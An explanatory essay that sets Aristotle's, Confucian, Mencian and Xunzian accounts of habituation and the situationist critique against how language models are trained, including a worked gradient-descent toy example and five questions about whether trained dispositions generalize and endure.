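# Theories of habituation and character formation, tested against the training of AI models

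## Dispositions, habituation and how a language model is trained

Habituation is the forming of a disposition, a lasting tendency to act, respond or judge in a certain way, through repeated action. Several ancient traditions made it central to their accounts of character. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just things. Confucians formed conduct through ritual, and Hindu, Jain and Buddhist thinkers explained how an action leaves something behind that shapes later actions. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce lasting tendencies by adjusting a program on very many examples of text. Their experiments record how far a trained tendency spreads beyond its examples and how long it lasts. The old accounts make claims about both, so the results can be compared with what those accounts would have led people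 to expect. This comparison does not depend on whether a model can have a character at all, which is disputed.

### Dispositions, habits and traits

Sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Philosophers describe a disposition like solubility by a stimulus condition (immersion in water) and a manifestation (dissolving). On the simplest analysis, a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes this analysis and criticisms of it.

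Two of the counterexamples matter for testing trained systems. A fragile glass inside packing material will not break when struck, because the packing masks the fragility without removing it. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam stands ready to tear it apart at the first tap, it would break if struck and so mimic fragility. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has lost the simple disposition and keeps only a more complicated one, to break when struck without packing. On either view, good behaviour under test conditions does not establish what a system would do under others.

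In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished habits from intelligent capacities, both of which are acquired dispositions. Drill builds habits, and each performance of a habit is a replica of the one before. A recruit, for example, repeats the same rifle movement until he could do it asleep. When someone exercises an intelligent capacity, each performance modifies the next. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests each step and keeps whatever works. Criticism and example build these capacities, though they also take plenty of drill.

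Ryle also noticed that some dispositions show themselves in only one way, as a smoker's habit does in smoking, while others have no fixed list of manifestations. The heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice* shows in her words, feelings and actions across many situations, and Jane Austen could not have reduced it to one response to one cue.

Character traits are open-ended in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person does more than avoid cheating. She prefers honest colleagues, dislikes stories of successful fraud, and counts "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something. The entry calls it reckless to ascribe a virtue on the strength of one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the agent's reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* similarly distinguishes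 doing a virtuous action from acting virtuously, which also requires having the right feelings and being the right sort of person. Character, then, is the standing set of such traits, and a tendency to repeat one act falls well short of it. Habituation here includes forming both narrow tendencies and these broader traits. Whether repetition alone can turn the first into the second is disputed.

### The stages of training

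A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training the model means changing the weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the broadest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) describes a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

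Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner a great deal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They may also come from an automatic check when an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics.

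Synthetic document training uses the same format as pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic uses it on Claude. Another model writes articles, stories and essays that resemble ordinary documents, and the base model trains on them before it learns to chat. These documents can describe a character at length and narrate its thinking without including any exchange between a user and an assistant.

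### What one repetition does

All four procedures rest on the same kind of step. A loss function measures how badly the model did on an example. For next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient says how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. The update moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

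new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

or, in symbols, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Take a toy model with one question, two possible answers and one weight for each answer, which serves as that answer's score. The answer that the trainer wants starts with a score of 0 and the other with a score of 1. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total, which gives the wanted answer 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. The gradient for each score is the current probability minus the target, and the target is 1 for the wanted answer and 0 for the other. That makes −0.73 and +0.73. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first score rises by 0.37 and the second falls by 0.37. The same example, repeated, gives this:

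| Repetitions | Score, wanted answer | Score, other answer | Probability of wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.03 | 74% |

The first repetition adds 16 percentage points and the fourth adds 7, because by then the gap between prediction and target is smaller and there is less to correct.

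So far this is Ryle's drill. A real model differs in that its answers to different questions depend on the same weights, so a step taken for one example also changes the response to others. Yi Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, worked out how much. After one small update on a training example $x_u$ with correct answer $y_u$, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other example $x_o$ is approximately

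$$-\eta \; A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gap between prediction and target, as in the toy case. $K$ measures how similar the two examples are for the model, by comparing how its scores on each respond to changes in the weights. $A$ adjusts the result according to what the model already predicts on $x_o$. Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 made the model more likely to answer "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar to a 4, but barely changed its answers for a 0.

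This gives a simple expectation to compare with every philosophical account, the similarity baseline: in a new situation, a trained model behaves as it did on the most similar training examples, and if none were similar, it behaves much as it did before training. But anyone who could choose how to measure similarity after the experiment, using the model's own gradients, could make the baseline fit nearly any outcome. The baseline is testable only if similarity is defined by features an observer can list beforehand, such as the subject, the format and the act performed.

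### Copying text and earning a reward

In the toy example, the model was given the desired answer and never had to produce it. Supervised fine-tuning generally works this way; Lambert writes that the model "never generates anything; it learns to imitate." *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training after pretraining, concludes that imitation can teach a model whatever a trainer can demonstrate, but nothing that a trainer can judge without being able to demonstrate.

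Reinforcement learning has the opposite limit, because it can only reward answers the model already produces. A model that gives the wanted answer on 27% of attempts earns rewards regularly, but one that gives it once in a billion attempts almost never earns one. *What Broke & Why* describes this problem with a search agent, which needed supervised examples before its outputs were well formed enough to grade.

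Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can produce quite different results. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models followed a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%, because the model kept giving compass directions. The similarity baseline would predict the collapse but not the gain.

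Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models that had reached the same level on a new task and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained to copy demonstrations. Models forgot more the further their output probabilities had moved from their starting point. Reinforcement learning keeps that distance small because it trains the model on its own outputs, which it was already somewhat likely to write. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers some theory for why copying causes more forgetting. It shows, for a simplified classifier, that even entirely correct demonstrations can cause forgetting, because the learner fits their incidental style along with their content.

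The evidence is mixed on whether a model has to act for itself to learn anything general.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tests when the training data are suitable. Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects when they used the same prompts with either method. There is a stronger case that learning from its own outputs helps a model retain what it has already learned than that it helps the model generalize to new situations.

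### Five questions

The accounts of habituation disagree with one another, or with the similarity baseline, on five points that training experiments can reach.

1. Does a narrow practice spread? Someone who practises honesty over money may or may not become less of a flatterer. With models, the test is whether training on one kind of task changes conduct on tasks of another kind. Some researchers explain such spread by personas, characters that the model has learned to simulate and that training can bring forward.
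2. Does the act count, or its purpose? Two people can hand over the same coin, one out of kindness and one for show. Developers can build the same contrast by keeping the model's outputs fixed and changing the request or the stated aim around them.
3. Are reasons needed? A learner might copy good conduct and come to understand it later, or never. The matching experiment compares examples of conduct alone with examples that also explain it.
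4. What must be there before practice begins? The traditions differ over how much nature or earlier experience supplies. A model brings its pretraining to every later stage, and the reward example shows why that matters: practice can strengthen only what already happens now and then.
5. How durable is the result? A settled character should withstand pressure and new circumstances. A model's tendency may fade under further training, or hold in conversation and fail once the model starts using software tools.

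### What counts as a fair test

Anyone who compares these centuries-old texts with recent experiments already knows how the experiments came out, and can nearly always find a passage that matches. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces a long debate over whether the difference matters. Karl Popper thought it did, objecting to theories so malleable that their defenders could adjust them afterwards to explain anything. He wanted predictions that risked failing. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that timing adds any weight. Keynes held that the strength of a hypothesis depends on the independent grounds for it and its fit with the evidence, regardless of whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first.

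Colin Howson gave an example that supports Mill and Keynes. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, notes the share that are black, and proposes that the urn holds about that share. The draws are used to form the hypothesis, and they also support it very well. But this works because a trusted model of the draws leaves only one number to fill in. No comparable model constrains an interpreter who applies Aristotle to a neural network and has to decide what counts as an action, a purpose or a learner. The ancient authors did not fit their theories to these experiments, but an interpreter could make those decisions to fit the results.

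An expectation therefore counts only if it meets two conditions. A reader who has never heard of the experiment must be able to derive it from the texts, and it must differ from what a rival account or the similarity baseline predicts. The second condition is close to Alan Musgrave's view that a prediction is novel when the best competing theory does not imply it. If developers fine-tune a model on polite refusals and it then refuses politely, every account predicts the result, so it doesn't favor any of them.

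Defenders who revise a theory after it fails a test need the same discipline. They may say that the practice was of the wrong kind, or that the disposition is present but masked, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Popper accepted such additions only if they had consequences that could be checked independently. The claim about a mask meets this standard if its defenders identify the mask and predict what the model will do without it.

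## Aristotle: repeated action produces a settled state

Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, thought that people get their intellectual virtues mostly from teaching and their virtues of character, such as courage, temperance and justice, from habit. He pointed out that the Greek word for "ethical" is a slight variation on *ethos*, the word for habit. The second book of his *Nicomachean Ethics* explains how habit produces a virtue.

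### Like activities, like states

Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues, like crafts, by practicing them. They become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. Sight is different, because people have it before they use it and do not get it by looking at things often. If virtue went against human nature, practice would be useless, just as nobody could train a stone to rise by throwing it up ten thousand times, because its nature is to fall. Nature gives people only the capacity to become virtuous through practice.

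The comparison with crafts also explains how people develop bad character. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why the craft needs teachers. People who face danger become brave or cowardly depending on whether they get used to feeling confidence or fear. Aristotle's general rule is that states of character arise from activities that resemble them. Repetition therefore strengthens what the learner actually does and the feeling that goes with it, even if the teacher intended something else.

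Once people have acquired a state, they exercise it in the same activities that produced it. Bodily strength comes from eating plenty and working hard, and strong people are best able to do both. Likewise, abstaining from pleasures makes people temperate, and temperate people find it easiest to abstain.

Aristotle takes the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as the sign of a person's state of character. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys abstaining is temperate, while someone who abstains but resents it is self-indulgent, so abstaining alone does not show how far a person's character has developed. Courage requires slightly less, only that a person stand firm without being pained. A good upbringing therefore has to train what children enjoy and dislike as well as what they do.

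### A state that is hard to change

Aristotle calls the settled state that practice produces a *hexis*, from the Greek verb "to have". In chapter 8 of the *Categories*, he contrasts a hexis with a mere condition. Knowledge and the virtues are examples of hexis, while being hot, chilled or ill is a condition because it can quickly give way to its opposite. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, quotes the chapter's description of a hexis as "permanent and hard to change". The difference is one of degree, since Aristotle allows that a condition might count as a hexis if it has lasted so long that it is almost impossible to change.

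A hexis is also more than a habit in the everyday sense. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that the same outward behaviour can come from different states, so the state cannot just be the repeated behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes a hexis as an active condition and says the idea that Aristotle recommended mindless routine comes from imprecise translation. A hexis is a disposition too stable for a single conversation to reverse.

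### Acting justly before being just

In chapter 4 of Book II, Aristotle raises a puzzle about the claim that people become just by doing just acts. Someone who does just acts seems to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically seems to know grammar already, so people would need to have justice before they could acquire it.

He replies that this is false even of grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone else dictated it, and knows grammar only when the sentence comes from their own knowledge. Virtue demands more again. A well-built house is good whatever the builder was thinking, but a person can do what a just person would do without doing it as a just person does. For that, Aristotle sets three conditions:

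1. The agent must act with knowledge.
2. The agent must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. The act must come from a firm and unchangeable state.

Crafts require only knowledge. For virtue, knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions count for everything. Beginners can do just and temperate acts before they meet these conditions, and they come to meet them by doing such acts often.

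This resolves the circularity but doesn't explain how a learner comes to act from the right motive. A child who repays debts a thousand times because a parent insists may well develop a firm tendency to repay, but might still not do so *because it is just*.

Aristotle's discussion of soldiers in Book III shows that the gap matters in practice. Professional soldiers fight well because experience has taught them which alarms are false, but they are the first to run when the enemy outnumbers them. Citizen-soldiers stay and die because they think flight is disgraceful. Aristotle ranks them closest to the truly brave, but does not count them as such because they act for honour and from fear of reproach. Both groups had stood their ground before, and their different motives showed only when they were outnumbered.

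### "The that" and "the because"

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, gave an influential account of how practice could close the gap. He starts from Aristotle's remark that students of ethics must begin with "the that", the knowledge that a particular action is noble or just, which only people with a good upbringing have. "The because" is understanding why the action is noble or just. Neither is a list of rules, since Aristotle doubted that rules could settle what justice requires in every circumstance. Learners pick up a general way of valuing things from scattered cases, and no set of rules fully captures it.

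Suppose a child's parents tell her that sharing is just, and she believes them. They make sure she shares, and in time she comes to enjoy sharing because it is just. Burnyeat argues that she can then say "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings" and mean something that a child who had only been told so could not. Enjoying just acts because they are just is already a way of valuing them for their own sake, which was Aristotle's second condition.

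A person with good habits may still have only "the that", the knowledge that certain actions are right. Full virtue also requires "the because", an understanding of why they are right. Aristotle's lectures were meant to supply this understanding to people who already had good habits, and he thought they would do nothing for anyone else. He compares people who take refuge in theory to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the instructions.

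Burnyeat's reading is weakest in its appeal to enjoyment. A glutton does not enjoy eating the right amount. Aristotle concedes that courage is painful, and that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant except insofar as it achieves its end. And if a child enjoys just acts only once she values justice, her enjoyment cannot explain how she came to value it. A defender of Burnyeat can say that the enjoyment and the valuing grow together gradually, which is believable for sharing toys but less so for standing in a line of battle.

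### Self-control, the unity of the virtues, and fixed vice

Book VII of the *Ethics* distinguishes virtue from continence, or self-control. Continent people do the right thing but have to overcome a desire to do something else, whereas virtuous people want to do what they judge right. Burnyeat says that the good, the noble and the pleasant are in harmony in a virtuous person, so that nothing is as tempting as the brave or temperate act itself. Continent and virtuous people behave alike as long as the self-control lasts, but if Aristotle is right, continent people should be more likely to act wrongly under strain.

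He also held that a person who has one full virtue has them all, because each requires practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), the ability to recognise what should be done in a particular situation and work out how to do it. Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, summarises his view in Book VI that nobody can be virtuous without practical wisdom, or practically wise without virtue. Aristotle rejected Socrates' stronger claim that the virtues are themselves forms of wisdom.

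The unity claim becomes more plausible when one considers how a single virtue can go wrong without the others. Someone who gives a friend money that he owes to a third person is being generous but unjust. For his generosity to produce right actions reliably, he must also notice what justice and the other virtues require. The argument applies only to full virtue, so a naturally kind child may still be timid.

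There is no such argument for the vices. Aristotle quotes a verse that people are good in one way but bad in many. Since vices come in opposed pairs, such as cowardice and rashness, no one could have them all. He also mentions people who are cowardly in war but generous with money and calm about losing it.

Aristotle holds that people cannot end a formed vice just by deciding to stop, but his texts differ on whether they can reform at all. In Book III he says that people make themselves unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking, so they are responsible for the result. They cannot undo it by wishing, just as a man cannot call back a stone he has thrown, or wish himself well after falling ill by ignoring his doctors. Aristotle even says that such people can no longer be otherwise. In Book VII he calls the self-indulgent incurable because they stand by their choices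 and regret nothing, while the incontinent, who give in to desires they disapprove of, feel regret and can be cured. He is more hopeful in the *Categories*, where he says that a bad person led into a better way of life might improve slightly, then a great deal.

### Mechanical training or training in judgment?

Scholars disagree about whether habituation is a kind of conditioning or already involves perception and thought.

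The mechanical reading has support in the texts. Aristotle places the virtues of character in the non-rational part of the soul and says that people do not acquire them through teaching. In the *Politics* he says that education must use habit before reason, and in the *Ethics* he compares the student's soul to soil that must be prepared before it can nourish seed. Howard Curzer, whose view Vigani discusses, infers that this preparation must come before teaching, and that even pointing out to a child which acts are virtuous counts as teaching. But this reading leads to what R. S. Peters called the paradox of moral education, in which mindless drill is supposed to produce thoughtful, self-critical adults but seems more likely to stunt them.

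On the cognitive reading, there is no paradox because habituation always involves thought. Jimenez quotes Burnyeat's claim that "practice has cognitive powers" and cites John McDowell's view that good habituation already yields a primitive form of practical wisdom. Vigani adds that, for Aristotle, the non-rational part of the soul can listen to reason and be persuaded by it. Aristotle also expects habituation to continue in adulthood, when it must overlap with teaching. Vigani argues that if habituation were mindless, learners would need only enforcers, but Aristotle says they need teachers.

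Jimenez takes a middle position, arguing that habit makes people care about the right ends, while experience teaches them to recognise those ends in particular circumstances and to find the means to achieve them. The professional soldiers had the experience without the good habits, and the citizen-soldiers the reverse.

The cognitive reading is stronger, mainly because of what "like activities" has to mean. Aristotle points out that the right amount of food for the wrestler Milo is too much for a beginner. Eating well therefore requires different meals in different cases, and a learner who keeps getting it right must be telling those cases apart. Such a learner resembles Ryle's mountaineer, though Aristotle gives more weight to feeling. A learner might tell cases apart without being able to give a reason, so the cognitive reading does not require explanations from the start.

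If habituation is mechanical, Aristotle's account predicts that a learner will repeat the practised response to familiar cues, which is roughly what the similarity baseline predicts. If habituation trains judgment, practice on varied cases should carry over to new cases that look different but call for the same virtue.

### The situationist objection

People may not have such settled states at all. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave 10,865 schoolchildren 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics. The correlation between any two tests averaged only about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one (Croom, 2014, *Vindicating virtue*), so a child who never stole might well cheat.

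In later experiments, researchers changed one feature of a situation and observed what adults did. The figures here come from Croom and from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

| Experiment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isen and Levin, 1972 | A woman dropped papers in front of people leaving a phone booth | 14 of 16 helped after finding a dime in the booth; 1 of 25 helped without one |
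| Darley and Batson, 1973 | Seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped and groaning | 63% helped when in no hurry, 45% in a moderate hurry, 10% when late |
| Latané and Rodin, 1969 | A crash and a woman's cries came from the next room | 70% helped when alone; 7% helped beside a stranger who did nothing |
| Milgram, 1974 | An experimenter told participants to give a screaming man ever stronger shocks (in fact simulated) | 65% went to the maximum of 450 volts |

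When Milgram described the experiment to other people, they predicted that at most 1 or 2% of participants would give the maximum shock.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such findings against Aristotle. They argued that if compassion were a firm state, finding a dime should not affect it so much. Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character. Doris, more cautiously, accepted that people behave consistently over time in very similar situations, and attributed this to "local" traits, such as being helpful after finding a dime. But he denied that most people have broad traits, such as honesty or compassion, that would show across very different situations. On his account, a single person has many local traits, some good and some bad.

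Some replies concern the evidence. The dime study ran into replication problems, although other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. In 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression, at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases, but most bystanders did not. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than 4 stepped in. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke doubts that the errors people make about character in the laboratory are widespread in their everyday judgments.

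The figure of 0.20 is also a correlation between single tests, and averages over many tests correlate more strongly. If every pair of honesty tests correlates at 0.20, children's averages over ten tests will correlate at about 0.71 with their averages over ten others. People can therefore differ fairly stably in their average honesty even when their single acts are only weakly correlated. This supports traits as averages, but Aristotle expected a just person to act justly on each occasion.

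Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that virtue is rare. He never thought that most people had it, and he says that the many obey fear rather than shame. On this view, most of the people in the experiments were not virtuous to begin with. Doris answers that the reply takes away much of the theory's appeal, which lay in describing a character that real people could acquire through a decent upbringing. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, unless Aristotelians say in advance what upbringing would be good enough to produce virtue.

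Rachana Kamtekar argues that Harman and Doris attacked the wrong idea of character. Aristotelian virtue involves judgment, so behaviour that looks inconsistent to an experimenter may make sense given the person's own values and plans. Milgram's participants may have thought they owed the experimenter obedience. But judgment can also depend on the situation. Darley and Batson thought some of the hurried students failed to notice that the man needed help. Edward Slingerland draws on Confucian sources to answer Harman and Doris.

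The reply that full virtue is rare is the most faithful to Aristotle, but it implies that ordinary practice will usually produce something less. Doris's local traits are a good candidate for what it produces.

### What the account leads one to expect

Aristotle's claims about practice can be compared with what trained models do, even though several philosophers, including Tabaczek (2024) in *Virtuous AI?*, doubt that machines can have human virtues. On the cognitive reading, Aristotle's claims suggest the following.

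1. *Does a narrow practice spread?* It should spread across the situations that concern one virtue, and not much further. Padding an expenses claim and taking too large a share of a joint prize have little in common on the surface, but both are unjust, so training on one should affect the other. A similarity baseline that goes by subject and format would miss this. Good practice could spread from one virtue to the rest only if the training also produced practical wisdom. Since nothing unites the vices, practice in one kind of wrongdoing should not make a model bad in general. If it does, that counts against Aristotle.

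2. *Does the act count, or its purpose?* Training on identical acts done for different purposes should leave different tendencies, and the difference should show once the incentive disappears, as it did with the soldiers. Aristotle gives only moderate support for this expectation. His beginners do not yet act for the right reasons, and they become just anyway. He never says how poor a motive can be before the practice stops working.

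3. *Are reasons needed?* Explanations without practice should achieve little. Practice without explanations should give a sound start that falls short in unfamiliar cases. The best results should come from practice first and reasons afterwards, and the order matters: the same explanations should do less if they come before the practice.

4. *What must be there before practice begins?* A capacity to acquire the virtue is enough, and the virtue itself need not be present. The earliest habits should matter most, since Aristotle says that habits formed in youth make all the difference. An interpreter still has to decide whether pretraining corresponds to human nature or to upbringing. Upbringing is the better match, because pretraining already forms tendencies through repetition. In that case, what a model learns early about good conduct should affect how well later training works.

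5. *How durable is the result?* After long practice, a tendency should survive contrary instructions, pressure and sudden changes of circumstance, and should give way only to long practice of the opposite. A model that resembles the continent person should do well in ordinary tests and fail under strain. The training arithmetic alone does not lead one to expect a settled state. In the earlier toy example, a single repetition of the opposite answer would undo about half of what four repetitions had built up, taking the wanted answer from 74% back to 58%.

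## The Confucians: ritual, example and what nature supplies

Confucius (551–479 BCE) said, "By nature, men are nearly alike; by practice, they get to be wide apart," and his followers argued over the remark for centuries. This is James Legge's translation of passage 17.2 of the *Analects*, a collection of sayings that several generations of followers put together. The Warring States Project, a group that studies early Chinese texts, uses "habitual action" instead of "practice". In the next passage, Confucius adds that only the wisest and the most stupid people cannot change.

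Confucius does not say whether the nature people share is good or bad. Two later Confucians, Mencius and Xunzi, gave opposite answers, and they also disagreed about what practice must do.

### Ritual and humaneness

Confucius considered *li*, or ritual, the most important practice. In *Xunzi's Ritual Model and Modern Moral Education* (2021), Lewis explains that the word covers sacrifices and funerals, everyday matters such as greetings and forms of address, and distinctions of rank and age. Lewis treats rituals as prescriptions for expressing respect.

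In *Analects* 12.1 the disciple Yan Yuan asks about *ren*, or humaneness, the chief Confucian virtue. Confucius answers that it consists in overcoming oneself and returning to ritual. Yan Yuan asks for details, and Confucius tells him not to look, listen, speak or move except as ritual allows. The Warring States Project takes the passage to mean that people come to humaneness by choice and are not born with it.

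But Confucius also asks what a man who is not humane could do with ritual (3.3). He says that grief matters more at a funeral than following the rules (3.4), and that the hard part of serving one's parents is the expression on one's face (2.8). So people become humane through ritual, yet ritual is worth little unless they are already humane. This is close to Aristotle's puzzle about becoming just by doing just acts. The learner has to perform the rituals before having the feeling that gives them their value.

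Confucius describes how long the feeling took to develop in him (2.4), though he has no theory of how it arises. He set his heart on learning at fifteen and took his stand at thirty. He was free of confusion at forty, knew what Heaven commanded at fifty, and heard it with a compliant ear at sixty. He could not follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds until he was seventy. By then, like Aristotle's virtuous person, he had no wayward desires left to control. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, thinks that this passage is probably a later addition, but that it shows how the school saw its founder.

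Confucius also says that if a ruler keeps people in line with punishments, they will evade them and have no sense of shame, but if he guides them with virtue and ritual, they will have a sense of shame and do what their roles require (2.3).

### Mencius: sprouts and extension

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, thought that everyone is born with the beginnings of virtue. He asks us to imagine a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well (2A6). He says anyone would feel alarm and pity, and not in order to please the parents, win praise or avoid hearing the child scream. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, stresses that the encounter has to be sudden, and that Mencius's claim is about how people would react, not whether they would save the child.

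Mencius names four of these beginnings, which translators often call sprouts. Pity can grow into humaneness, shame into righteousness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. He says people have these sprouts just as they have four limbs. Someone who develops them fully can protect the whole world, he says, while someone who neglects them can't even look after his own parents.

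Developing a sprout means extending it, as Mencius shows in a conversation with King Xuan of Qi (1A7). The king had seen an ox on its way to slaughter, could not bear its whimpering, and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was stingy. Mencius tells him that he acted out of humaneness, and that he spared the ox and not the sheep because he had seen only the ox. He then asks why a king who is kind to an animal does nothing for his own people. The king is not using his kindness, just as a man who can lift half a ton but says he cannot lift a feather is not using his strength. Mencius advises him to treat the old people in his own family properly, then extend that treatment to the old people in other families.

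Mencius points to a feeling the king already has and turns his attention to other beings who should arouse it. He is not accusing the king of inconsistency, since he says there was no harm in exchanging the ox for a sheep, even though the sheep had as good a claim to be spared.

The story also shows that a good response does not extend to other cases by itself. Mencius gives a second example in 6A10. A beggar will refuse food that someone has trampled on, even if he needs it to live. Yet people accept a salary of ten thousand measures of grain without asking whether it is right.

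Sprouts need the right conditions. Mencius says that trees once covered Ox Mountain, but people from the large city nearby cut them down, and then cattle and sheep ate the new shoots (6A8). Visitors who see the bare slope assume that nothing ever grew there. People likewise assume that a man whose daily conduct has destroyed his better impulses never had any. These impulses recover a little each night, but he damages them again each day, until he is not far from a beast. Occasional help is not enough either. Mencius explains that his rare audiences with the king achieve little, just as no plant can grow with one day of sun and ten of frost (6A9).

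Effort can also do harm, as Mencius shows with the story of a farmer in the state of Song who worried that his plants were growing too slowly and pulled on each of them, so that they withered (2A2). The story comes in a discussion of moral courage, which Mencius says grows from many right acts over a long time. Nobody can gain it through a single right act, and it starves if a person's actions leave his own heart dissatisfied. Mencius therefore believes in repetition as firmly as Aristotle does, but he thinks the learner has to endorse what he repeats.

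### Xunzi: deliberate effort and accumulation

Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, started from desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Xunzi* explains that by "nature" he meant the faculties, capacities and desires that people have from birth. One of these is a fondness for profit, and people who simply follow it fight and rob one another. So chapter 23 of his book calls human nature bad, though the Chinese word is closer to "detestable" and does not imply that people love evil for its own sake. Some scholars doubt that Xunzi wrote the chapter.

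On his account, whatever is good in people comes from *wei*, or deliberate effort, which covers all the traits and habits they acquire by their own conscious actions. He compares this to a carpenter steaming a crooked piece of wood and forcing it straight. But in chapter 1, a craftsman steams a straight piece and bends it into a circle. The translation in Ohebsion's *Hsun Tzu* adds that drying the wood in the sun will not make it straight again, so it keeps its new shape without further force.

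The effort works by accumulation (*ji*). Enough earth makes a mountain, and enough goodness makes the mind of a sage. Even a lame turtle can travel a thousand *li* (here a unit of distance) if it keeps going. Xunzi writes in chapter 8 that long habituation to custom alters first a person's consciousness and then his character (translated in Tavor 2013, *Xunzi's Theory of Ritual Revisited*). But the learner must not be "of two minds" because, as Xunzi explains in chapter 21, there is only one Way and the sage is never of two minds about it. Practices that contradict each other would not accumulate in this way.

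What the learner accumulates comes from outside, in roughly this order:

1. **Study.** Learning begins with reciting the classics, which include records of government and a collection of songs, and ends with ritual.
2. **Ritual.** Ritual gives a feeling a form and a limit. In chapter 19 Xunzi defends three years of mourning for a parent on the ground that a great wound takes long to heal. During the funeral rites the mourners adorn the body, move it further away by stages, and in time return to ordinary life. They express their grief in full, and the rites also bring it to an end.
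3. **Music.** Songs do for the emotions in general what mourning does for grief. People cannot suppress the urge to express themselves, so the sages left them songs that channel it.
4. **A teacher.** The teacher shows what the texts and rites require, and judges when a particular student may depart from them.

Lewis (2020), in *Xunzi's Ritual Program as a Response to Han Feizi's Criticism of Confucianism*, explains how ritual changes what people desire. People also have a sense of approval, which they can use to check their desires, and ritual educates it. At first ritual only restrains the learner, but as he keeps following his better judgments and thinks about what the rituals are for, he comes to value them. By the end of chapter 1 of the *Xunzi*, the gentleman has trained his eyes, ears, mouth and mind not to want what is wrong, and he takes pleasure in what is right.

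Xunzi doesn't fully explain how ritual began. If goodness comes only from ritual, whoever invented ritual did so without having benefited from it. He says the sages saw where unlimited competition leads, and that their rituals work because they fit distinctions people naturally make, such as the one between old and young. This explains why ritual suits human beings, but not fully why the first sages, born with the same desires as everyone else, cared enough to invent it.

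### How far the two disagree

Despite their opposing slogans, Mencius and Xunzi both thought that anyone can become good, that many people don't, and that it takes long effort in decent surroundings. Part of their dispute is about the word "nature". Mencius used it for what a living thing becomes under the right conditions, or its tendency to become that. Xunzi used it for what is there at birth. A manuscript from about 300 BCE uses it in much the same way, so Mencius's usage may have been the unusual one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Xunzi complained that Mencius had failed to separate people's nature from their deliberate efforts.

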